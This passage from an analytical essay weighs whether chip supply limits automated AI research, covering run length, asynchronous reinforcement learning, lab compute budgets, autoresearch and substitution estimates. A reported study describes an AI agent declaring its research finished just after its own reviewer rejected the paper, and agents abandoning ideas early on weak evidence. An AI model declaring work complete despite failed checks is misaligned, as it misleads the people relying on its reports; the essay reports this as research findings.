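The lower of these limits is 20 times the size of the 145-day run. Performing 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at the same speed and utilization would take about 3.2 million chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the largest fleet among the five laboratories it covers. So in 2025 the supply of chips was a much tighter limit on the largest runs than the difficulty of using them together. That could change within a few years if fleets keep growing at recent rates.

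### Why very long runs lose to later ones

A laboratory that can't get more chips could train for longer, but a run mostly uses the methods available when it began. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats this as a choice about when to start a run that must finish by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, while starting later gives it better chips and algorithms.

If progress multiplies what a month of training can achieve by g every year, a run of T years that ends on the fixed date achieves an amount proportional to

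T / gᵀ

which is largest when T = 1 / ln(g). Epoch's current estimates are that algorithms improve 3 times a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance for the same money each year. Then g is 4.05, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch's own central estimate, which has a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at the current rate, they will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

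A training run can be much shorter or longer than the formula's ideal length and still achieve most of what the ideal run would. With the same number of chips, a run of either 145 days or 14 months would achieve 87% as much. The 145-day run would also free the chips for other work almost four months sooner than the ideal run, which is a good reason to stop well short of the limit.

Faster research would make long runs even less attractive. If automated researchers improved algorithms tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best run length would drop to 4.6 months. Each run would finish sooner but do less computing.

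The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a run can't use improvements made after it starts. The second assumption is only partly true, because Epoch thinks engineers can add newly delivered chips during a run. A new model design is harder to adopt, since the parameters already trained may not fit it.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Laboratories first train a model mainly on existing text, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In each attempt, called an episode, the model works on a task, such as fixing a program, and receives a score. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

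In the simplest version, the laboratory starts a set of episodes with the current parameters, waits for all of them to finish, makes one adjustment and starts the next set. If an episode takes 8 hours and the model needs 1,000 adjustments, the total is

1,000 adjustments × 8 hours = 8,000 hours, or 333 days

The formula for repeated tests applies here too, with the length of an episode as the turnaround time. More chips can run more episodes at once, but they can't run the parts of one episode in parallel, because each action depends on the result of the previous one. Faster chips shorten the time the model spends producing text, but they do less to shorten the time it spends waiting for a website to respond or for a long test of its program to finish.

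Waiting for the slowest episode also wastes chip time. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, reports that a few episodes take far longer than the rest. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in a method that tests slightly altered copies of a model, where the machines that finish first stand idle until the last one is done.

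Asynchronous training removes the common stop. Some chips run episodes continuously and start a new one whenever an old one ends, while others adjust the parameters each time enough results have come in. If enough episodes are under way to allow an adjustment every half hour, 1,000 adjustments take 500 hours, or 21 days. Each episode still lasts 8 hours, so by the time its result is ready, the model has changed 16 times since the episode began. Engineers call this gap staleness, and it sets a new minimum:

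shortest time = adjustments × episode length / largest acceptable gap

A gap of 1 gives the original 333 days. A gap of 16 gives 21 days, and a gap of 50 would give less than a week, if the model still learned properly from results that old. Corona had a similar problem when it launched pairs of rockets so close together that the second launch could make little use of the results of the first.

Researchers are still studying how large the gap can be. *Stale but Stable* (2026) warns that high staleness can significantly worsen the finished model, and proposes smaller adjustments for the stalest data. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), discarding old episodes may remove too many of the harder problems, because those take longest.

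Solar Open 2's developers partly avoided this choice by giving the model new parameters in the middle of an episode, so the episode's later parts were fresher. They left out of the training only the parts that were too stale. They also collected several batches of episodes before the first adjustment, because otherwise the model would have learned only from short ones at first.

A common method compares each attempt with others at the same task, so it can't use an early result until the others are ready. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids this wait by comparing scores across different tasks, which lets it use each attempt as soon as it ends.

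These results show that laboratories can avoid most of the 333 days, but the exact number is harder to estimate. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, the new method reached its best score after 2 hours and 54 minutes, sooner than the ordinary synchronous and asynchronous methods. That is less time than one 8-hour episode takes, so the result is weak evidence about training on tasks that take a working day.

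Asynchronous training also doesn't help a researcher learn within the first 8 hours whether a new method works on long tasks. Epoch AI expects research cycles to slow as reinforcement learning moves to longer runs.

### Runs that broke down or disappointed

The formula for run time assumes that nothing fails. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers limit the lost work by saving the parameters often and restarting from the last copy, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At the same rate of faults per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

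A run can also finish properly and produce a model that isn't worth its cost. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. Less than two months later it announced it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation. OpenAI probably got more improvement from extra reinforcement learning than it would have from another, larger main run. Its data centres kept growing, so a lack of chips is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again, though perhaps not for long.

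These cases are only partly like a failed flight test, because the hardware survives. A failed Corona launch destroyed its rocket and camera, but OpenAI could use the chips that trained GPT-4.5 for its next model. It could not recover the months of chip time used for GPT-4.5.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Final runs, which produce the models that companies release, use a surprisingly small part of research budgets. Denain and Wu compared three companies using press reports, stock-market filings and estimates of the FLOP used to train each released model.

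| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went into experiments, synthetic training data, and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share may be higher because it learned from the leading laboratories which ideas work, and so needed fewer experiments of its own. Z.ai should have had the same advantage, but its share is close to OpenAI's. All three figures are rough, and one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs.

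The share of spending that goes to experiments also overstates how much computing they do. Research chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after jobs fail, while engineers try to keep the chips in a final training run busy all the time. Automated researchers that noticed a failed job at once and had the next one ready could recover some of that idle time without new chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, and free access at most another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, up from about 51% a year earlier. The last two figures are partly Tom's Hardware's estimates.

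Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of that 66% went to final runs. If the shares in the table applied, final runs would have used between 6% and 15% of all Anthropic's compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

Final runs can delay a project even if they take a small share of its spending. Los Alamos cost 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget, but its work determined the date of the plutonium test in the last few weeks. If a final run used a tenth of a laboratory's research chips for 145 days, moving all the research chips onto it would cut the run to about 15 days at best, but all other experiments would stop during that time. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource", so it can reassign chips in this way. It also reports that customers want more compute than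 it has, so it could earn money by using research chips to serve them instead.

### Waiting for chips, buildings and power

A laboratory that needs more compute than it has must wait longer than any of these runs lasted. Anthropic attributed the compute it had in 2026 to purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier. With that lead time, the 145-day run could be completed two or three times before new capacity arrived.

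A chip can't be used until several supply chains have delivered, so the last one to deliver determines when it can start running. New chip plants usually take the longest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which only a few companies make, and memory plants also take years to build.

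The data centre itself can be much quicker to build. In 2024 xAI set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in 122 days, partly because it used an existing factory building. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough electricity at first. At a new site, connecting to the grid can take longer than constructing the building.

Anthropic's contracts, as Tom's Hardware lists them, show how far ahead a laboratory was buying in late 2026. The table gives five of them, with capacity arriving between 2026 and 2031:

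| Supplier | Hardware | Value | When capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | up to $120.5 billion | full capacity expected in December 2026 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | at least $44.9 billion | contract starts in November 2026 |
| Broadcom | Google's TPU chips | about $161.2 billion | some in 2026, more from 2027 |
| AMD | AMD chips | expected to exceed $20 billion | first part in 2027 |
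| Google and others | Google's TPU chips | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 |

Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Like the Manhattan Project, Anthropic is paying for production before it knows what it will produce. The risk is smaller for Anthropic because a chip bought for one training method will usually run the next one as well, whereas Hanford's plutonium could not be used in the gun-type bomb Los Alamos had planned for it.

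A laboratory can also get compute sooner by paying more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones and helped push it into a loss in the third quarter of 2026. Crash programs do the same when they can buy from other people's stock. This works for one laboratory, but it mostly moves chips from one user to another, so the industry as a whole still has to wait for the plants.

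Those plants were producing quickly by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

Epoch AI expects growth in compute to slow. It guesses that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to lead times, because larger projects need new plants and power stations, while smaller ones can use spare capacity. On that assumption, OpenAI would get a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030.

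There was little sign of such a slowdown up to 2025. The power used by OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

The shortage may have been easing by the end of 2026. In December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared under a banner headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Demand may have been weakening, or buyers may have lacked sites with enough power for the servers.

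### Two differences from uranium and plutonium

The comparison with fissile material fails in two ways, and both make a shortage of chips less severe than a shortage of plutonium.

Training doesn't use up the chips. The Hiroshima bomb used up its uranium, and a second one would have needed another 64 kg. When a 145-day training run ends, all but a few broken chips are ready for the next job the same day. A data centre is therefore more like the F-1 rocket engine's test stands, which engineers used again and again.

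A laboratory can't save up computing time as Oak Ridge saved up uranium. If 100,000 chips stand idle for a day, that day's computing time is lost. Chips also go out of date. Epoch AI assumes that nobody will train another frontier model on the A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Older chips can still serve customers and run small-scale experiments after they are no longer useful for the largest training runs.

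The second difference is algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast it improves. Epoch estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, and its range is an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the improvement at about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei's figure is openly a guess and Gundlach and colleagues worked from prices.

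If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the training run that takes 145 days today would take 48 days on the same chips a year from now. The combined bomb cores increased the number of bombs that Hanford's plutonium could supply by a similar factor, but this happened only once, while the estimates for AI describe a gain of that size every year. During the 12 to 18 months a laboratory waits for new chips, better algorithms would make its existing chips 3 to 5 times as productive.

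Even when the number of chips is fixed for the next year, researchers can get more out of them with a better training recipe. A more efficient recipe could cut the 145-day run by two-thirds, although having the complete recipe on day one would not shorten it. But researchers find most better recipes through experiments, which run on the same chips.

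## Small automated experiments and whether their results carry over

Many of those experiments are very small. In March 2026 an AI agent run by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent two days trying about 700 changes to the training of a small language model without his help. If most progress in AI can come from tests like these, which take minutes and cost almost nothing, the comparison with plutonium plants and rocket engines largely fails. However, a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one, which weakens this argument.

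### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy started from nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply, which he had spent months tuning by hand. One measure of its progress is how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. adlrocha's *Auto-research* puts the original training of GPT-2 at 168 hours and about $43,000. By early 2026, nanochat needed about two hours and $48 on eight H100 chips, at roughly $3 per chip per hour.

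Karpathy called the new system autoresearch. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent, a language model that can write and run code, edits the training script. It may change the structure of the model, the size of the batches or the rule for adjusting the parameters.
2. The script trains a small model for five minutes, whatever the change was.
3. The script then measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. The score doesn't depend on how a model splits text into pieces, so the agent can compare different designs fairly.
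4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous script.

A person writes the general instructions but doesn't approve individual changes. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent found 20 changes that helped in Karpathy's two-day run. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, and its training time fell by 11%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) gives the times as 2.02 hours before and 1.80 after.

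It is unclear what hardware Karpathy used for the 700 experiments. The standard version of autoresearch runs one experiment at a time on one chip, at about 12 an hour. That allows at most 576 in two days, so he must have used more chips, shorter runs or somewhat more time. Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* describes nanochat as training on a machine with eight H100s, and Garry's List mentions a separate autoresearch run on eight H100s, where the agent kept 29 of 276 changes. But eight chips working separately could have finished 700 five-minute experiments in a little over seven hours, so he probably didn't run eight that way for the full two days.

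If each of the 700 experiments used one chip for five minutes, together they took 58 chip-hours and cost about $175. Autoresearch can run 43 experiments on one chip in less than four hours, while the F-1 team took a month to run that many engine tests.

Compute is still the slowest step in this loop. The agent runs 12 five-minute experiments an hour, so training takes up almost all of its time, and an agent that thought ten times faster would hardly finish sooner. Autoresearch therefore looks rather like Oak Ridge by the free-design test. But each wait lasts only five minutes, and renting more chips shortens the search. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented chips, gave an agent 16 of them. The agent took about 8 hours to match the best score that a simulated single-chip run reached in about 72. By Amdahl's formula, a ninefold speedup from 16 times the chips means that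 only about 5% of the work was serial. This is one result from a company with a stake in the outcome, but it suggests that most of these experiments could run at the same time.

Better judgement would also shorten the search. Only about one change in 35 was useful, so an agent that guessed right half the time could have found 20 useful changes in 40 experiments, which take less than three and a half hours on one chip.

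Some of the gains may not be real. If 680 of the 700 changes were useless and each had a 1% chance of looking better by luck, the agent would have kept about seven of them by mistake. In one early run, an agent kept a change that only replaced the random seed, the number that starts a script's random choices, from 42 to 137. adlrocha reports that some gains from one session failed to appear in the next, and that Karpathy himself called the results "fragile". Running hundreds of experiments against the same test text makes this worse, because the agent gradually selects changes that happen to suit that text. Karpathy's trial on the larger model is better evidence that the gains are real, since changes kept by luck on the small model would be unlikely to produce an 11% gain on another one.

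Most of the changes are also modest. Prime Intellect ran agents on a similar contest, where the goal is to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed score using as few updates to its parameters as possible. The winning improvements refined the rule for making those updates. But agents can go further when someone tells them where to look. In a forum exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026), Karpathy said that he had told his agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent found changes to the model's design as well as better settings, and the training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

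### The backlog in laboratory science

In most sciences, an agent that proposes 700 ideas only adds to the laboratory's work. Google, Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT surveyed 637 scientists in 2026. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The team recruited them through online panels, so the sample may overrepresent frequent users of AI.

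A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month and starts producing fifteen will have a backlog of 60 after a year. The extra ideas are useful only if its scientists can tell which ten to test each month. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that it had not examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

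Checking also takes time away from new work. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Scientists may be able to check a proof or code by reading it or running a program, but to check a predicted protein function they have to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

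Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery most in fields where researchers can test ideas entirely on a computer. AI research is such a field, so it is more like autoresearch than biology. He added that even these fields depend on access to compute, affordable simulations and good data.

### Agents that left their budgets unspent

Autoresearch works because five minutes of training gives the agent a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried questions that don't come with such a number. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when data in a table differs from the data a model was built for.

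An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for model usage, separate credits for renting chips, and full web access. The researchers who had written the original papers helped set these budgets and then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235, so each had about 60% of its budget left. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewing program had rejected the paper again.

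The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, and the team had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents failed mainly because they gave up on their best ideas too soon. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, on weak evidence, and used the remaining days to argue that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called that conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts. Reviewing programs found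 many of the flaws that human reviewers found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This time the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left when it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale. The agent's paper had many of the same weaknesses.

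Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading. The team that ran the study discloses some of its members doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Still, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows a similar pattern. It removed the proposed method from five published papers and asked agents to find a method that beat the existing baselines. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, and its results stopped improving after about 9 of the 24 hours allowed.

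Extra compute would have done little for these agents, because their judgement was the slowest step. They saved money partly by running experiments too small to settle anything, while the original papers took months of work and far more chip time. An agent with better judgement would probably have asked for more compute, which could then have become the slowest step. The unspent money therefore doesn't show that a good automated researcher would need little compute.

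OpenAI's researchers seem to value both compute and help with the thinking. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked them what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Both trades were hypothetical, so the answers may differ from what researchers would actually give up.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the NeurIPS experiment, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect fast progress where success is easy to measure, such as making AI systems more efficient. They don't think this will lead to explosive progress across AI research. Karpathy also expects less of agents outside measurable work. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. But a laboratory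 short of chips needs efficiency, so even agents that are good only at measurable work could ease the shortage, provided their improvements also work in the large models that use most of the chips.

### How researchers predict a large run

To predict a large run, researchers train several small models of increasing size and record each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss usually falls in a regular way as compute rises, towards a floor that no amount of training can get below. A common formula is

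loss = E + A / Cᵃ

where C is the training compute, E is the floor, and A and a are numbers that researchers fit to the small runs. Suppose the loss is 1.00 above the floor at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 0.70 at 10¹⁹ and 0.49 at 10²⁰. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of what remains, so the prediction for 10²² FLOP is 0.24, and nobody has to pay for that run to make it.

To judge a change, researchers can fit one curve with it and one without it, then ask how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute. If the new method has its own numbers B and b, and the same floor, then

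gain = (A / B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If b equals a, the second factor disappears and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with compute, and a small test underestimates the gain at larger scales. The table compares two hypothetical changes. The first gives a gain of 1.5 at every scale. For the second, b is 30% larger than a, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

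| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the first change | Gain from the second change |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.5 | 256 |

Autoresearch would keep the first change and discard the second. The nanochat documentation on Mintlify lists a full training run of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that took 3.04 hours on eight chips. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in five minutes, and the second change does harm at that amount of compute.

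A researcher who tested the second change at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would see its gain rise from 0.5 to 2. Training with and without the change at all three sizes would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half as much as the nanochat run. So testing at several sizes can reveal a change that a single small test would miss, and it can still take little compute. The prediction for 10²⁶ FLOP would be much less certain, because the trend could flatten anywhere in the seven powers of ten beyond the last test.

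### Advances that showed their value only at scale

Real improvements include both compute-independent and compute-dependent advances, terms Josephson (2025) uses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* A compute-independent advance already helps small models and continues to help as they grow. A compute-dependent advance gives little benefit, or even does harm, until a model uses a lot of compute. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago looked for both in successive versions of well-documented model families, including GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek.

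One of his compute-dependent examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it relates the words in a text to each other. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so the benefit was hard to see. The technique became important as models grew, and large ones such as Google's PaLM used it. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

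Josephson's group also tested several advances on a model with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as the full GPT-2. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, while multi-query attention gave no gain in training. He estimates that the transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to compute-dependent advances and concludes that a shortage of chips would slow the search for the next such advance.

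That percentage depends on how one combines the gains. Efficiency gains multiply, so a gain of 50 times and a gain of 3.5 times together give 175 times. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, the 3.5 accounts for about a quarter of the total. Small gains can also accumulate. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. If they multiplied fully, thirteen improvements of 1.2 times would together exceed one of 10 times.

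The case for compute-dependence also relies heavily on one invention. Josephson notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his group found were the transformer and some of its derivatives. The group didn't check its classifications by training models at several scales, and it left out reinforcement learning and other methods that developers apply after the main training. The evidence shows that some advances look useless in a small test, but it is too limited to show how common such advances are.

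Josephson counts DeepSeek's most important methods as compute-dependent, but the company's V3 model suggests that a laboratory doesn't need the most compute to exploit such advances. V3's final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of the 30.8 million that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used on more powerful chips.

### How large the deciding test has to be

There is also good evidence that small runs often predict the results of larger ones. The 20 autoresearch changes worked on a model with twice as many layers as the one the agent had used. Nanochat's contest rules require an improvement to work at several model sizes. Layer normalization has remained useful through a very large increase in scale.

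However, Karpathy's test covered only a small part of the increase in scale. The 145-day run described earlier uses about 12 million times as much compute as the full nanochat run on Mintlify's list, so an 11% gain on a model of nanochat's size is weak evidence about a run that large. Settings are especially likely to need retuning, because the best value for one size of model may be wrong for another. Rocketdyne had a similar problem when it scaled up the H-1's injector for the F-1.

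Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though fewer of the world's training runs are at the frontier. Josephson calls this a fair point, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Such experiments may be large enough for researchers to find a compute-dependent advance without a frontier-scale run.

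His reply also supports Davidson's side. As chips improve and laboratories acquire more of them, they can run tests that used to be too large. If a new method's benefits were visible at the scale of GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, a laboratory with a cluster like Colossus could detect them in an afternoon. But each test would occupy the whole cluster, so the laboratory could run only a few a day and nothing else at the same time.

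The larger tests quickly use more compute than the small ones. Testing each of Karpathy's 20 changes separately on the larger model would have taken about 320 chip-hours, more than five times as many as all 700 small experiments. He tested them together instead, which took about 16 chip-hours. Testing changes together is a good way to save compute when most of them help, but it doesn't show which ones do, and a harmful change can hide the benefit of a helpful one.

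Automated researchers could therefore produce and screen far more ideas than a laboratory can test at larger sizes. They would save the most compute by predicting which small results will carry over, so that fewer ideas need larger tests. The savings depend on how close to frontier scale the experiments that decide whether an idea works must be. Economists' estimates also depend heavily on this.

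Reinforcement learning on long tasks is harder to study in small experiments. A smaller model needs less compute for each action, but an hour-long program test takes just as long. The small model may also fail every attempt at a task that a large model can sometimes do. In that case, even many small experiments would not show whether a new training method helps.

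## Economic estimates of how far thought can replace compute

The value of millions of automated researchers depends on how far their thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well workers and machines can replace each other. It measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The few estimates for AI research range from about zero to 2.6, which is too wide to show whether a fixed supply of chips would hold back research.

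### The production function and its ceilings

The usual formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experiment compute, and L is thought, meaning research work by people or AI systems. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, says how much compute matters at the starting point. With equal weights (α = 0.5), 1% more of either input speeds progress by about 0.5%. The last symbol, ρ, sets how easily one input replaces the other, and it gives the elasticity of substitution, σ:

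σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Economists call the inputs complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1). When ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), known as Cobb-Douglas.

Now hold compute at 1 and let thought grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so the pace can never exceed

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace (2^5) if ρ = −0.2 and about 5.7 times (2^2.5) if ρ = −0.4. There is no ceiling if ρ is 0 or higher.

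| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the thought | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

The first row is Amdahl's formula with α in place of p. The other rows are more optimistic because in them researchers can partly make up for missing compute by choosing better experiments.

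The ceilings also depend heavily on the weights. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to about 6 if compute has a weight of 0.7, and rises to about 410 if its weight is 0.3. Equal weights are a convenient assumption, so the difference between a ceiling of 20 and one of 40 means little.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI laboratories. Its data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Its tables report 27 company-years, although these dates add up to only 25.

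Laboratories publish little of what the calculation needs, so most of the inputs are themselves estimates:

- **Staff.** Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, which does not separate researchers from other employees.
- **Research compute.** Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of each company's models in a given year and divided by three. The one-third came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year.
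- **Wages.** Financial statements covered DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- **Price of compute.** They used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, converted into dollars per FLOP.

The method assumes that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. If so, the amount of compute it buys per employee follows the relative price:

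ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where K is now research compute in FLOP, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff. At σ = 1, the company buys ten times as much compute per employee and splits its budget as before. At σ = 0.5 it buys only about three times as much, and at σ = 2 it buys 100 times as much.

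On this basis Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make thought and compute strong substitutes.

They then tried a second definition. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, a laboratory's real input is the number of such experiments it can afford:

E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, x is 1,000. With E in place of research compute, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

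An invented example shows how changing one definition can reverse the answer. Over several years, a laboratory's wages stay the same, its staff grows 10-fold, and a FLOP becomes 10 times cheaper. Its research compute and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold.

If compute is measured in FLOP, compute per employee has grown 100-fold and its price has fallen 10-fold, so σ is ln 100 / ln 10 = 2. If compute is measured in frontier experiments, the laboratory can run as many as before, which is a tenth as many per employee. The price of an experiment has risen 100-fold, because each one uses 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per FLOP. σ is then ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5.

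In both versions the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If compute has become cheaper, the laboratory is substituting it for something else. If compute has become more expensive, the growing share suggests that the laboratory can't do without it.

It is hard to choose between the two definitions. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. That favours the second definition, but training runs grew steadily along with much else in the industry, so the change could have other causes. The second estimate also uses weaker data. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which makes each company's number of frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

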